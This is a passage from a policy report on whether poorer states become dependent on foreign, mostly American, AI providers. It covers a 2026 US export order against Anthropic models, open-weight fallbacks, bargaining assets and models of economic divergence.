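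In Hirschman's account, this power comes from the gains from trade. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a health ministry pays an American company $2 million a year for an AI service that answers patients' calls, and that replacing it with nurses would cost $30 million a year. Ending the contract would cost the ministry an extra $28 million a year. The company would lose $2 million in sales, or 0.004% of its total if it sells $50 billion a year. A better AI service would leave the ministry better off but more exposed to a threat to end the contract.

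Liu and Yang measured the power that countries have over their trading partners. They find that China has outsized influence and the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Countries still spend little on AI subscriptions compared with goods, so figures on the value of trade could miss much of the power that American AI companies give their government.

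Decades later, in *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his own book for stopping too early. He argued that the weaker country usually gives the relationship far more attention than the stronger one does, and so works harder to escape it.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a disruption hurts a country before it has had time to adjust, and vulnerability is how much it still hurts after the country has adjusted as well as it can. When Arab producers cut oil supplies in 1973, prices jumped in both the United States and Japan, but Japan was much more vulnerable because it had almost no oil of its own. A tax office that loses its AI model for an afternoon and then switches to another is sensitive but not vulnerable.

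Latin American writers of the 1960s and 1970s asked whether poor countries could develop at all while rich ones set the terms. Theotonio Dos Santos, a Brazilian economist, defined dependence as a situation in which the growth of one economy conditions another's. Dependent countries grow only as a reflection of growth in dominant countries, which can expand on their own, and the effect on the dependent countries can be good or bad. He thought technology had become the main channel of dependence after 1945, because foreign companies charged royalties for their machines or brought them in as their own investments instead of selling them outright. An AI subscription is similar in that the customer pays to use a model without owning it.

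That definition is too broad here. South Korea's growth in the 1960s depended heavily on American demand, and the country still became rich. *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), by Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto, gives a more careful account. It argues that a dependent country can industrialise, as Brazil was doing, so rising income doesn't prove that a country has avoided dependency. It also argues that some people inside the country gain from the arrangement and defend it. A contractor who earns a commission on every foreign AI licence, for instance, has little reason to help a ministry switch.

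Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why a few governments have so much of this power. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off or watch what they do. The United States and the European Union did not have to own SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries most messages between the world's banks, to pressure it into disconnecting Iranian banks in 2012. The companies that run frontier AI are hubs of the same kind, and most of them are American.

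### How AI differs from oil and steel

A customer who uses an AI model over the internet can lose access at once, because the provider's computers produce each answer on request. A country that imports oil can store it, and members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. Steel imports carry even less risk, because bridges already built remain usable if the steelmaker stops selling. An AI provider can also shut out one ministry or one nationality and keep serving everyone else.

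A seller can also make its AI less useful to a customer without withdrawing it, by raising the price, replacing the model or refusing certain requests. The seller also sees the customer's questions. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use one of its strongest models, to detect misuse. American law lets the authorities demand data from American companies wherever the servers are.

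AI is much easier to replace than oil. A refinery built for one grade of crude may need months of work before it can use another, while a programmer can often point software at a different company's model in an afternoon. Testing the new model takes longer, especially in a hospital. AI cut-offs are also fast, so the damage depends on whether a replacement is ready before access ends.

Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* compares control over AI with control over energy in the twentieth century, and adds that a foreign supplier can remotely change the terms on which AI is used. The comparison may become accurate, but in 2026 most poor countries would get through a month without AI with little trouble, while a country without fuel would see its transport stop within weeks.

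### Four conditions for dependency

A state is AI-dependent when all four of these conditions hold:

1. An essential function runs on the AI, such as paying pensions, sending out ambulances or protecting the power grid.
2. A foreign company or government can withdraw the AI or change its terms.
3. The state can't get a substitute working in tolerable time.
4. The state holds nothing comparable that it could withhold in return.

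The second condition draws on Farrell and Newman, the third on Keohane and Nye, and the fourth on Hirschman. Cardoso and Faletto are also relevant to the third, because a substitute is of little use if officials and contractors who profit from the foreign system block the switch.

The third condition for dependency holds when switching to another model takes longer than a function can wait, so a state can be dependent on foreign AI for one function but not for another. Suppose a government needs five days to switch. Monthly payroll can wait that long, so the condition does not hold for payroll. An ambulance line can wait only ten minutes, so the condition holds unless the government already has a tested replacement running beside the first system.

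### The order of 12 June 2026

The clearest test of the second condition came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company would need a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

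Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, Americans included. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that access to all its other models would continue.

#### The reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. He gave no specific finding about the models. Anthropic later explained that the immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

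Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. In its own tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. On that evidence, the order kept nothing in the Amazon report out of foreign hands. However, Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and it also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A government could reasonably worry about that ability spreading, even if the Amazon report was a poor reason to issue the order.

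Anthropic was already in conflict with the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. Nobody has shown that this conflict caused the June order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that no other department had reviewed it, and said the law did not require such a review.

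#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. An export control regulation also lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Just Security notes that Commerce had often sent these "is informed" letters to companies that sold chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

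The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the order stretched these powers in three ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. And it applied a rule about the military intelligence services of particular countries to every foreigner. A bill then before Congress would have given Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that authority.

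Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the order (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). An American legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

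#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, an early case of staged access for defenders of computer systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which assurances had changed the government's mind.

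The service was slightly different when foreign customers regained access. Anthropic had added a filter that stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. Those requests then went to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company also promised to give the US government earlier access to future models for testing. It worked out these changes with the government, and foreign customers had no part in the talks.

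The order shows that a government can end foreign access to a frontier model within hours and without warning, which is strong evidence for the second condition. It is weak evidence for the other three because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly any state could have built an essential function on it. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, writes that African ministries and clinics were beginning to build on the service. That may be true of commercial AI in general, but Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says, more convincingly, that few institutions depended on this model.

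Commerce did not aim the order at poor countries, and customers could switch to Opus 4.8 straight away. But the older models stayed available because Commerce had not listed them. If remote use of a model counts as an export, the same reasoning could cover any American model. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

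Earlier cases came closer to targeting particular people or countries. The French AI and Digital Council notes in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Abdillahi adds a case of changed terms from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and American companies therefore sold deliberately weakened security products abroad.

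### How other governments reacted

India reacted quickly, much as Hirschman would have expected of the weaker partner. S. Krishnan, the senior official at its technology ministry, raised the "kill switch" with American officials at a summit in Washington less than two weeks after the order. He said afterwards that they had assured him access, once provided, "will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) explains that he wanted this settled before India built such models into its public digital systems.

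An assurance given on the sidelines of a summit has some value because breaking it would embarrass Washington, but it doesn't bind the next Commerce Secretary. India's government seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that by early July the country's technology ministry was building its own capacity to test critical software for weaknesses instead of waiting for Mythos 5. Others in India called for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and wider use of open-source and Chinese models (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*).

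The European Commission warned that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal said that "the AI war has already begun", according to European Business Magazine. African governments learned of the order from the news. In draft AI strategies, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya had already called their dependence on American technology companies a threat to security and sovereignty, according to iAfrica. South Africa had said the same in a draft it withdrew in April because the AI tools used to help write it had invented some of the citations.

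These reactions show alarm about what could happen next. They don't describe hospitals or tax offices that stopped working in June.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the four conditions to states that are difficult to classify.

| Case | Essential function on AI | Foreigners can withdraw it | No timely substitute | Nothing comparable in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry running a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers | Yes | Not the copy it has | Not while the servers work | Usually true | Not dependent |
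| Germany | For some functions | Yes, for American models | For the strongest models | False | Exposed, not dependent |
| Gulf state hosting American data centres | Increasingly | Yes | Depends on preparation | Probably false | Borderline |
| State with almost no AI | No | Nothing to withdraw | Does not arise | Often true | Excluded |

A ministry that uses a Chinese model should first ask where the model runs. If its software sends each question to a company's servers in Beijing, the ministry depends on a foreign company just as it would with an American provider, and it is also subject to whatever content rules the Chinese government imposes. Abdillahi describes the choice between American and Chinese providers as a choice between two foreign dependencies. If the ministry has downloaded the model and runs it in its own building, neither government can switch it off.

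Germany relies on American models and has no equally capable substitute. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, says the French company Mistral has fallen far behind in the past two years, and that Europe lacks the data centres and power generation to catch up (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to build its own capable models anyway. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete, and would rather secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats.

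Röttger's proposal assumes, correctly, that the United States wants things from Europe. Germany belongs to a market that American companies would hate to lose, and German firms make parts that the chip industry needs. Losing access to American AI could still be very expensive for Germany, since companies across its economy use AI. But Germany does not meet the fourth condition, because it could impose large costs in return.

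Hosting American data centres may protect a Gulf state less than it seems. American export controls generally apply to the technology and the company, wherever the server is, so the US government could order a company to stop serving customers from a building in Abu Dhabi. The French council reached the same conclusion about data centres in France, though it thought they might help in negotiations. A Gulf government might deter such an order by threatening to cut power to the building, which would hurt the company's customers elsewhere, but carrying out the threat would not restore the service.

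The United Arab Emirates is taking a larger risk than most countries because it wants to run its whole government on AI by 2027. Losing access to American models would be a nuisance if it has tested its own Falcon models in the same jobs. Otherwise, some of its public services could meet the first three conditions, and it would have only its leverage to rely on.

A state with almost no AI is excluded rather than dependent, since no foreign government can threaten to take away something the state doesn't have. Exclusion is not safer in any useful sense. The state loses the income and better services that AI would bring, which the delay estimates try to measure. Dependency does the most damage where the old way of doing the work has disappeared. A village that gets medical advice from an American model and then loses it is back where it started, unless the government closed the clinic in the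 meantime.

Most poor countries in 2026 are much closer to exclusion than to dependency, because few of their essential functions run on AI. That could change within a few years, partly by accident. A donor may pay for a health tool that runs on one American company's model, and the ministry may never ask who can turn it off. Vota suggests requiring funders to answer that question before they release the money.

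### Open-weight models as a way out

Open-weight models offer the most practical way to avoid this dependency. Anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can copy them and run the model without the maker's help, and a later licence change can't delete the copy. Vota argues that a small model running on a health worker's phone therefore has no kill switch.

A model's size determines the equipment it needs. The memory it needs, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. The table's figures are for four bits per parameter, a common compression that slightly reduces accuracy, and exclude the memory needed for the text being processed.

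| Model | Parameters | Memory | Typical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM, for five African languages | 0.4 billion | 0.2 GB | Cheap phone |
| AfriqueQwen, for 20 African languages | 14 billion | 7 GB | Good laptop |
| Apertus, built in Switzerland | 70 billion | 35 GB | Workstation with a large graphics card |
| A model the size of the first Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Server with eight large AI chips |

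AfriqueQwen shows how countries can adapt open-weight models. Researchers in Montreal further trained Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on African languages. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and in late 2026 they trail the best American models by some months.

A ministry could keep one of the largest as a fallback for about $143,000 a year. If a suitable server costs $300,000 and lasts five years, it costs about $90,000 a year at 15% interest. Electricity might add $13,000, and two engineers at local salaries $40,000. These figures are invented but reasonable. One server could support a tax office or a national health line, though not a whole economy. For functions like these, a poor state that prepares in advance can avoid meeting the third condition.

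A country that runs an open-weight model still relies on foreigners for several things, starting with chips. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%, according to figures Rohozinski cites. Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. But losing access to new chips takes effect slowly. If a tenth of a country's remaining chips fail each year and it can't replace them, it still has 59% of them after five years, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in one evening.

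Running a model on computers rented abroad gives foreigners back the power to switch it off. Lelapa AI, the South African company that made InkubaLM, rents its chips overseas and works at hours when it is night in Silicon Valley. However, a company that holds its model's parameters can move to another provider, including one outside the United States. Moving might take days, which would be acceptable for payroll but not for ambulance services.

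Updates are harder to replace. A downloaded model contains no information about events after its training, and users may find security weaknesses that only its maker has the means to fix properly. The maker may also stop releasing open-weight models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to continue, and wants Europe to have several providers of its own.

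Open-weight models may depend on American ones. The French council thinks Chinese developers almost certainly caught up partly through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's answers. If Washington keeps the best American models away from foreigners, Chinese companies will have less to learn from, and their open-weight models may fall further behind. A government that expects a good new open-weight model every few months is therefore partly exposed to American decisions.

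A downloaded Chinese model can run offline, so it need not send anything to its maker, but it may still give slanted answers on subjects that matter to the Chinese government or contain deliberately planted flaws. Tests can catch some of these problems. Switzerland published its Apertus model in full, including how it was made, which makes checking easier, but few models that open are as capable as the best Chinese ones.

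Vota accepts most of these limits but argues that the risk has still changed for the better. A country with its own copy now risks missing the next improvement rather than losing a service it already uses, so it has time to plan.

That holds for work in which an old model stays good enough. A model that translates clinic forms or sorts tax returns in 2026 will do the job about as well in 2030. But it will be less useful for finding weaknesses in a country's power grid or banking software, because attackers will have newer models by then. India's ministry chose to build its own testing capacity for this work, and it has a large technology industry to draw on. Malawi could run the same open-weight model as India but would struggle to find the engineers to act on the weaknesses it finds.

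## How much bargaining power countries without leading AI would keep

An open-weight model gives a poor state something to fall back on if foreigners withdraw their AI, while leverage gives them a reason not to withdraw it. But a state can lose leverage through no fault of its own. If AI makes the American economy many times larger, a government that can bargain with Washington in 2026 may have little that Washington wants in 2040.

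### The permanent periphery

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects most of the world to lose its bargaining power. He assumes that AI will keep improving quickly, that American companies will collect most of the gains, and that power will go to whoever has the best AI. Americans who lost their jobs could still vote, and their government could tax the companies, but workers laid off in France or Nigeria would have no vote in the US and no claim on its tax revenue.

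The argument assumes that American companies will ration their best models, that having the best models matters wherever rivals compete directly, and that countries without them will lose bargaining power even while their people get richer.

AI companies have reason to choose their customers because rivals can copy a model by training on its answers, criminals can misuse it, and computing power is scarce. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a Mythos model to a list of organisations that at first included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to lengthen the list, the US government objected. OpenAI then restricted its own cybersecurity model, and an executive order gave the US government up to 30 days of exclusive access to new frontier models before their public release. The June order against Anthropic soon followed.

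This is good evidence of rationing of models that can find software flaws, but weaker evidence of rationing of ordinary commercial AI, which American companies still sell to most customers who can pay. Fable 5 itself was back on sale worldwide within three weeks.

By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. A delay that short would do little damage to most of an economy. In Latham-Proença's formula, a constant two-month delay makes a country only about 3% poorer, even if machines take over all work. Leicht counters that a short delay can matter in activities that are contests. A bank's defences have to be good enough to stop the attackers it faces, so last year's model may be useless if the attackers have this year's. He expects the same in financial trading and in services that AI provides at scale.

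In June, Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed that a few months' lead in research may hardly matter while a new product takes 24 months to reach customers, though it would matter more as factories speed up. The premise that a small lead in AI matters is therefore strong for hacking and trading but unproven for most production. A Malawian clinic that uses AI to translate forms isn't competing with anyone, but a Malawian bank has to defend itself against the same hackers as a bank in London.

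Countries without leading AI would lose leverage partly because their exports would shrink relative to the American economy. Suppose a country's exports to the United States equal 1% of American income. If American income grows 23-fold, as in Latham-Proença's central case, and the exports triple, they fall to 0.13% of American income. A threat to stop selling would then have little effect. Leicht thinks life in such a country would keep improving, much as it might have in an 18th-century society that chose better sailing ships over the Industrial Revolution. But the country would be vulnerable to more advanced militaries, as that society's navy would have been to steamships.

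Countries that control something the leading economy can't do without would lose bargaining power more slowly than ordinary customers or suppliers as their economies shrink relative to the leader's. If AI data centres need a particular mineral or machine in proportion to their size, losing it hurts more as they grow, so the country that controls it keeps its leverage until someone finds a substitute.

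Leicht writes mainly about rich middle powers such as France, Japan and South Korea, which have advanced economies to lose and valuable assets to trade, and discusses poor countries only briefly. He thinks poor countries have a harder task in many ways, but are less likely to make the middle powers' mistake of retreating behind trade barriers, because they have few vital assets to waste on it. However, a country would also need those assets to trade for access to leading AI.

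Leicht doubts that middle powers can shelter their industries and rejoin the world market later, as South Korea and Taiwan did, because middle powers have ageing populations and no catch-up growth ahead of them. Many poor countries have young populations and most of their catch-up growth still to come, which gives them one advantage in his account.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Leicht assumes that the leaders pull far ahead. Tom Davidson examines how far ahead they could get in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all human work. An economy could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger.

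In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is its size, Y, multiplied by a constant, k. Its size at time t is then

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is its starting size. The table shows two economies with k at 0.01.

| Periods | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 1.05 | 13 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.1 | 36 |
| 12 | 200 | 1.14 | 176 |

The larger economy starts by growing at 8% per period and the smaller one at 1%. By the tenth period the rates are 40% and 1.1%. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after 12.5 periods, which is impossible, so it can describe growth only for a limited time, before something such as energy or land runs short.

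The formula treats each country as if it grew alone, so Davidson does not expect events to follow it. When countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold, since Britain's share of world output rose eight-fold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

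No country makes everything it needs, and the United States would struggle to make advanced chips without foreign machines. Davidson thinks this dependence would slow a country leading in AI but not stop it. If losing trade reduced every country's output by two-thirds, a leading country that produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half. It would also recover quickly if its output was doubling every year or faster.

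Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with American training methods. AI also needs factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States, and competing American companies would be eager to sell AI to a German factory that builds robots. To outgrow the world, the American government would have to block many of its companies' best sales. Davidson thinks that would take either a small group seizing power or an alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian rivals. A leader that did get ahead might make its position permanent by taking control of solar energy in space.

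Being outgrown by the countries with leading AI would change less for the poorest countries than for France, because the American economy is already thousands of times larger than Malawi's. A deliberate block on technology would harm them more, because poor countries catch up by copying technology from richer ones. If an alliance restricted access to chips and AI in order to outgrow China, a poor country outside the alliance could lose access too, even if it was nobody's rival.

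### When an early lead lasts

Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the same question in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc, in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Copying narrows the gaps, but wider use can improve the AI, which encourages still wider use, and profits can pay for more hardware.

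When hardware is plentiful, a lead that would otherwise fade grows if

β × ρ > a × b

where β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, ρ is how strongly better AI widens its use, and a and b are the rates at which the leads in quality and in use fade. If both leads fade at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With β and ρ at 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the gap grows. With both at 0.1, it is 0.01 and the follower catches up.

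Nobody knows the real values of the model's parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about 20% of them. In 39 to 62%, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and the leader ended up about 30% richer on average.

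Most of the 100-fold gaps depend on the assumption that the lead in AI quality widens by itself, as it would if AI sped up its own improvement and followers couldn't copy it fast enough. The input ranges led to this in about five-eighths of the runs, and those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Only about 5% of the other runs (82 of roughly 1,500) produced one. Leicht thinks better AI models are already helping companies build better ones, but the simulation can't show whether they will improve faster than followers can copy them.

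In Sytsma's model, the follower could also act once the leader was five times as rich, by restricting the leader's chip supply and slowing its investment in hardware. A medium-strength effort prevented a 100-fold gap in 6% of the cases with self-improving AI and 68% of the cases without it. Acting earlier generally worked better. A poor state cannot deny chips to the United States, and the model leaves out third countries and trade between the blocs. But it suggests that countries with something to trade will get better terms before the gap opens.

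The White House's Council of Economic Advisers took a more cautious approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026). It considered whether AI would cause a second Great Divergence, but compared only current indicators and mostly left aside AI that could do all human work. American companies invested $109 billion in AI in 2024, compared with $9 billion of private investment in China, although Chinese public spending was much larger. The Council reported that the United States had about 74% of AI computing capacity, based on a dataset that covers only 10 to 20% of the world's total. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of generative AI use.

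These figures show which countries lead but not whether the lead will last. Seven countries had models among the world's top 200, and Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by only 11 months. The published estimates that the economists list for AI's effect on output range from about 1% to more than 45%. Their paper also promotes the administration's policies, including "global dominance through technology exports". That aim gives buyers a little leverage, because an administration that wants the world to use American AI has some reason not to frighten its customers.

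### What a country can bargain with

An asset gives a country leverage if losing access to it would hurt the other side more than accepting the deal the country wants. The table applies that test to the main candidates.

| Asset | Who holds a strong version | What poor countries might hold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the chip supply chain | Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | Almost nothing | Others may learn to make the same part |
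| Minerals | China | Cobalt in the Democratic Republic of Congo, copper in Zambia | Other suppliers, foreign-owned mines |
| Energy and sites | Gulf states, Norway | Hydropower in Ethiopia | Citizens need the power too |
| Military bases | Japan, Germany | Djibouti | The host may rely on the foreign troops |
| Votes in international bodies | Every state | Every state | Many decisions don't bind the great powers |
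| Domestic market | European Union | India, and few others | Small spending on AI |
| American and Chinese rivalry | States that both powers want | States that both powers want | The two could reach an agreement |

Countries in the chip supply chain have the strongest position. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and no other company can yet replace them. Leicht advises countries that control a bottleneck like this to keep investing in it, and others to look for new ones. AI may invent a medicine, for example, but someone still has to test and manufacture it. He suggests German and Japanese factories and India's drug industry as candidates. India is the only country on his list that this report counts as poor.

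Minerals are the most promising asset for many poor countries. The United States had signed more than 28 critical-minerals agreements by July 2026, as the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), partly to reduce its reliance on China. The United States is clearly willing to negotiate for minerals, but each new supplier weakens the others' bargaining position. Copper provides most of Zambia's export earnings but only a few per cent of the world's supply, so an export ban would hurt Zambia far more than the buyers. Gallium, which goes into some chips, gives suppliers more leverage because so little of it comes from outside China. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that data centres could need more than 10% of today's gallium supply by 2030.

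Military bases can give a country more bargaining power than minerals because they are hard to move. Leicht thinks a country with enough leverage of this kind could secure AI access without building any data centres. Djibouti, which hosts both American and Chinese forces, could plausibly ask for such access. Votes at the UN give less leverage. African states hold 54 of the 193 seats in the General Assembly, enough to shape a resolution on AI, but such resolutions don't oblige an American company to sell anything.

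A state with a small market has little leverage over AI companies. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that these companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Even in Canada, a rich country, Meta blocked news on Facebook and its other platforms in 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law. A poor country that taxed AI companies on its own would run the same risk, so it has good reason to act with its neighbours.

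Rivalry between the United States and China may help poor countries more than it helps Britain or Japan. A post in Forethought's newsletter advises middle powers to make a switch to China credible, if necessary by threatening to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment, but acknowledges that this is far outside ordinary politics for American allies. A poor country that already buys from both sides can threaten to switch without breaking an alliance, though Washington would also lose much less if it left.

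### What the United States and China are offering

The American AI Exports Program helps companies sell American AI abroad as a package. By July 2026 it had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected, according to IANS. In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia, or groups of companies. They now get priority in export reviews, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026).

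The consortia are only the sellers, and in early December it was too soon to count buyers, rich or poor. Companies could begin applying for support on 30 November, and each application must concern a particular export opportunity, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI Firms* (2026) explains that government help with a sale is also conditional. The rules favour countries that already have a customer with money, so a health ministry in Malawi would probably need a donor or a development bank to pay.

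Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in June, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the US government should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals companies would make anyway. That criticism matters most for poor countries, since companies have little commercial reason to go there first. The Commerce Department has since been setting up a National SI Center as the main gateway for these exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026).

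The United States also gives some countries easier access to AI goods than others. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). A Commerce Department rule of 16 November restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The embargoed countries include South Sudan, one of the poorest in the world, whose embargo dates from 2018.

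China's offer to poor countries is less formal and in some ways easier to accept. A ministry can use Chinese open-weight models without a contract with Beijing or an export licence from Washington. But it has no guarantee of access to future models, and Leicht thinks Chinese companies are already moving away from open release. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries, but his offer is much vaguer than a supply contract.

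It is hard to count who has accepted China's offer of AI models, because people can download them without a government agreement. Researchers in Montreal, for example, adapted Qwen for African languages without any government signing anything. China is less able to supply hardware. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that almost all Chinese models have been trained on American chips, and China needs those chips itself, so it has few to spare for countries such as Ethiopia.

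### Would the proposed strategies work for a poor state?

#### Infrastructure for access

Leicht's preferred strategy is for these countries to offer American companies sites, electricity and political support for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their best models. In a separate essay on importing AI, he recommends a national agreement that covers both government and private firms, because an ordinary subscription leaves the AI company free to change its terms. He wants the agreement to protect the buyer from rising prices, rationing when computing power is short, and a complete cut-off.

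A country can limit price rises by keeping the ability to switch models, and reduce the danger of rationing by buying from data centres in several countries. Leicht accepts that no contract rules out a cut-off. He suggests secure domestic servers for the most sensitive work, and a less capable model from a trusted ally as a fallback.

Hosting large data centres in exchange for computing power is a sensible plan for Norway or the United Arab Emirates. Malawi could not host a one-gigawatt campus, which would use more electricity than its whole grid can produce, but a poor state also needs far less computing power in return. A company that built a 100-megawatt data centre could reserve 1% of it for the host. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, that share would power about 700 chips, enough for almost 90 eight-chip servers. Each server could support something like a tax office.

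The host should own the reserved servers and run open-weight models on them. If it accepted a discount on an American service instead, Washington could end the discount with another order like the one in June. An American company might refuse these terms, or the Commerce Department might refuse to license the chips, but 700 chips are a small concession.

#### A pooled model

The most ambitious plan is for allied democracies to build a frontier model together. Leicht told Reed that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million of Nvidia's advanced chips. Each six months of delay would add about $100 billion. The group could afford it, but the United States could withhold the chips and the AI coding tools that researchers rely on, or retaliate over trade and intelligence. Leicht thinks only this plan would fully protect the middle powers, but that they probably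 won't carry it out.

For poor countries the cost alone is prohibitive. It is about $125 billion a year, or roughly $85 for every person in Africa, and many African governments spend much less than that per person on health. Segal doubts that even middle powers can control their own AI, let alone developing economies. Poor countries could pool smaller things, such as chips, translated data and the engineers who test open-weight models for flaws. They could also negotiate as a group, so that a company would risk losing twenty customers instead of one.

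#### Alignment with one power

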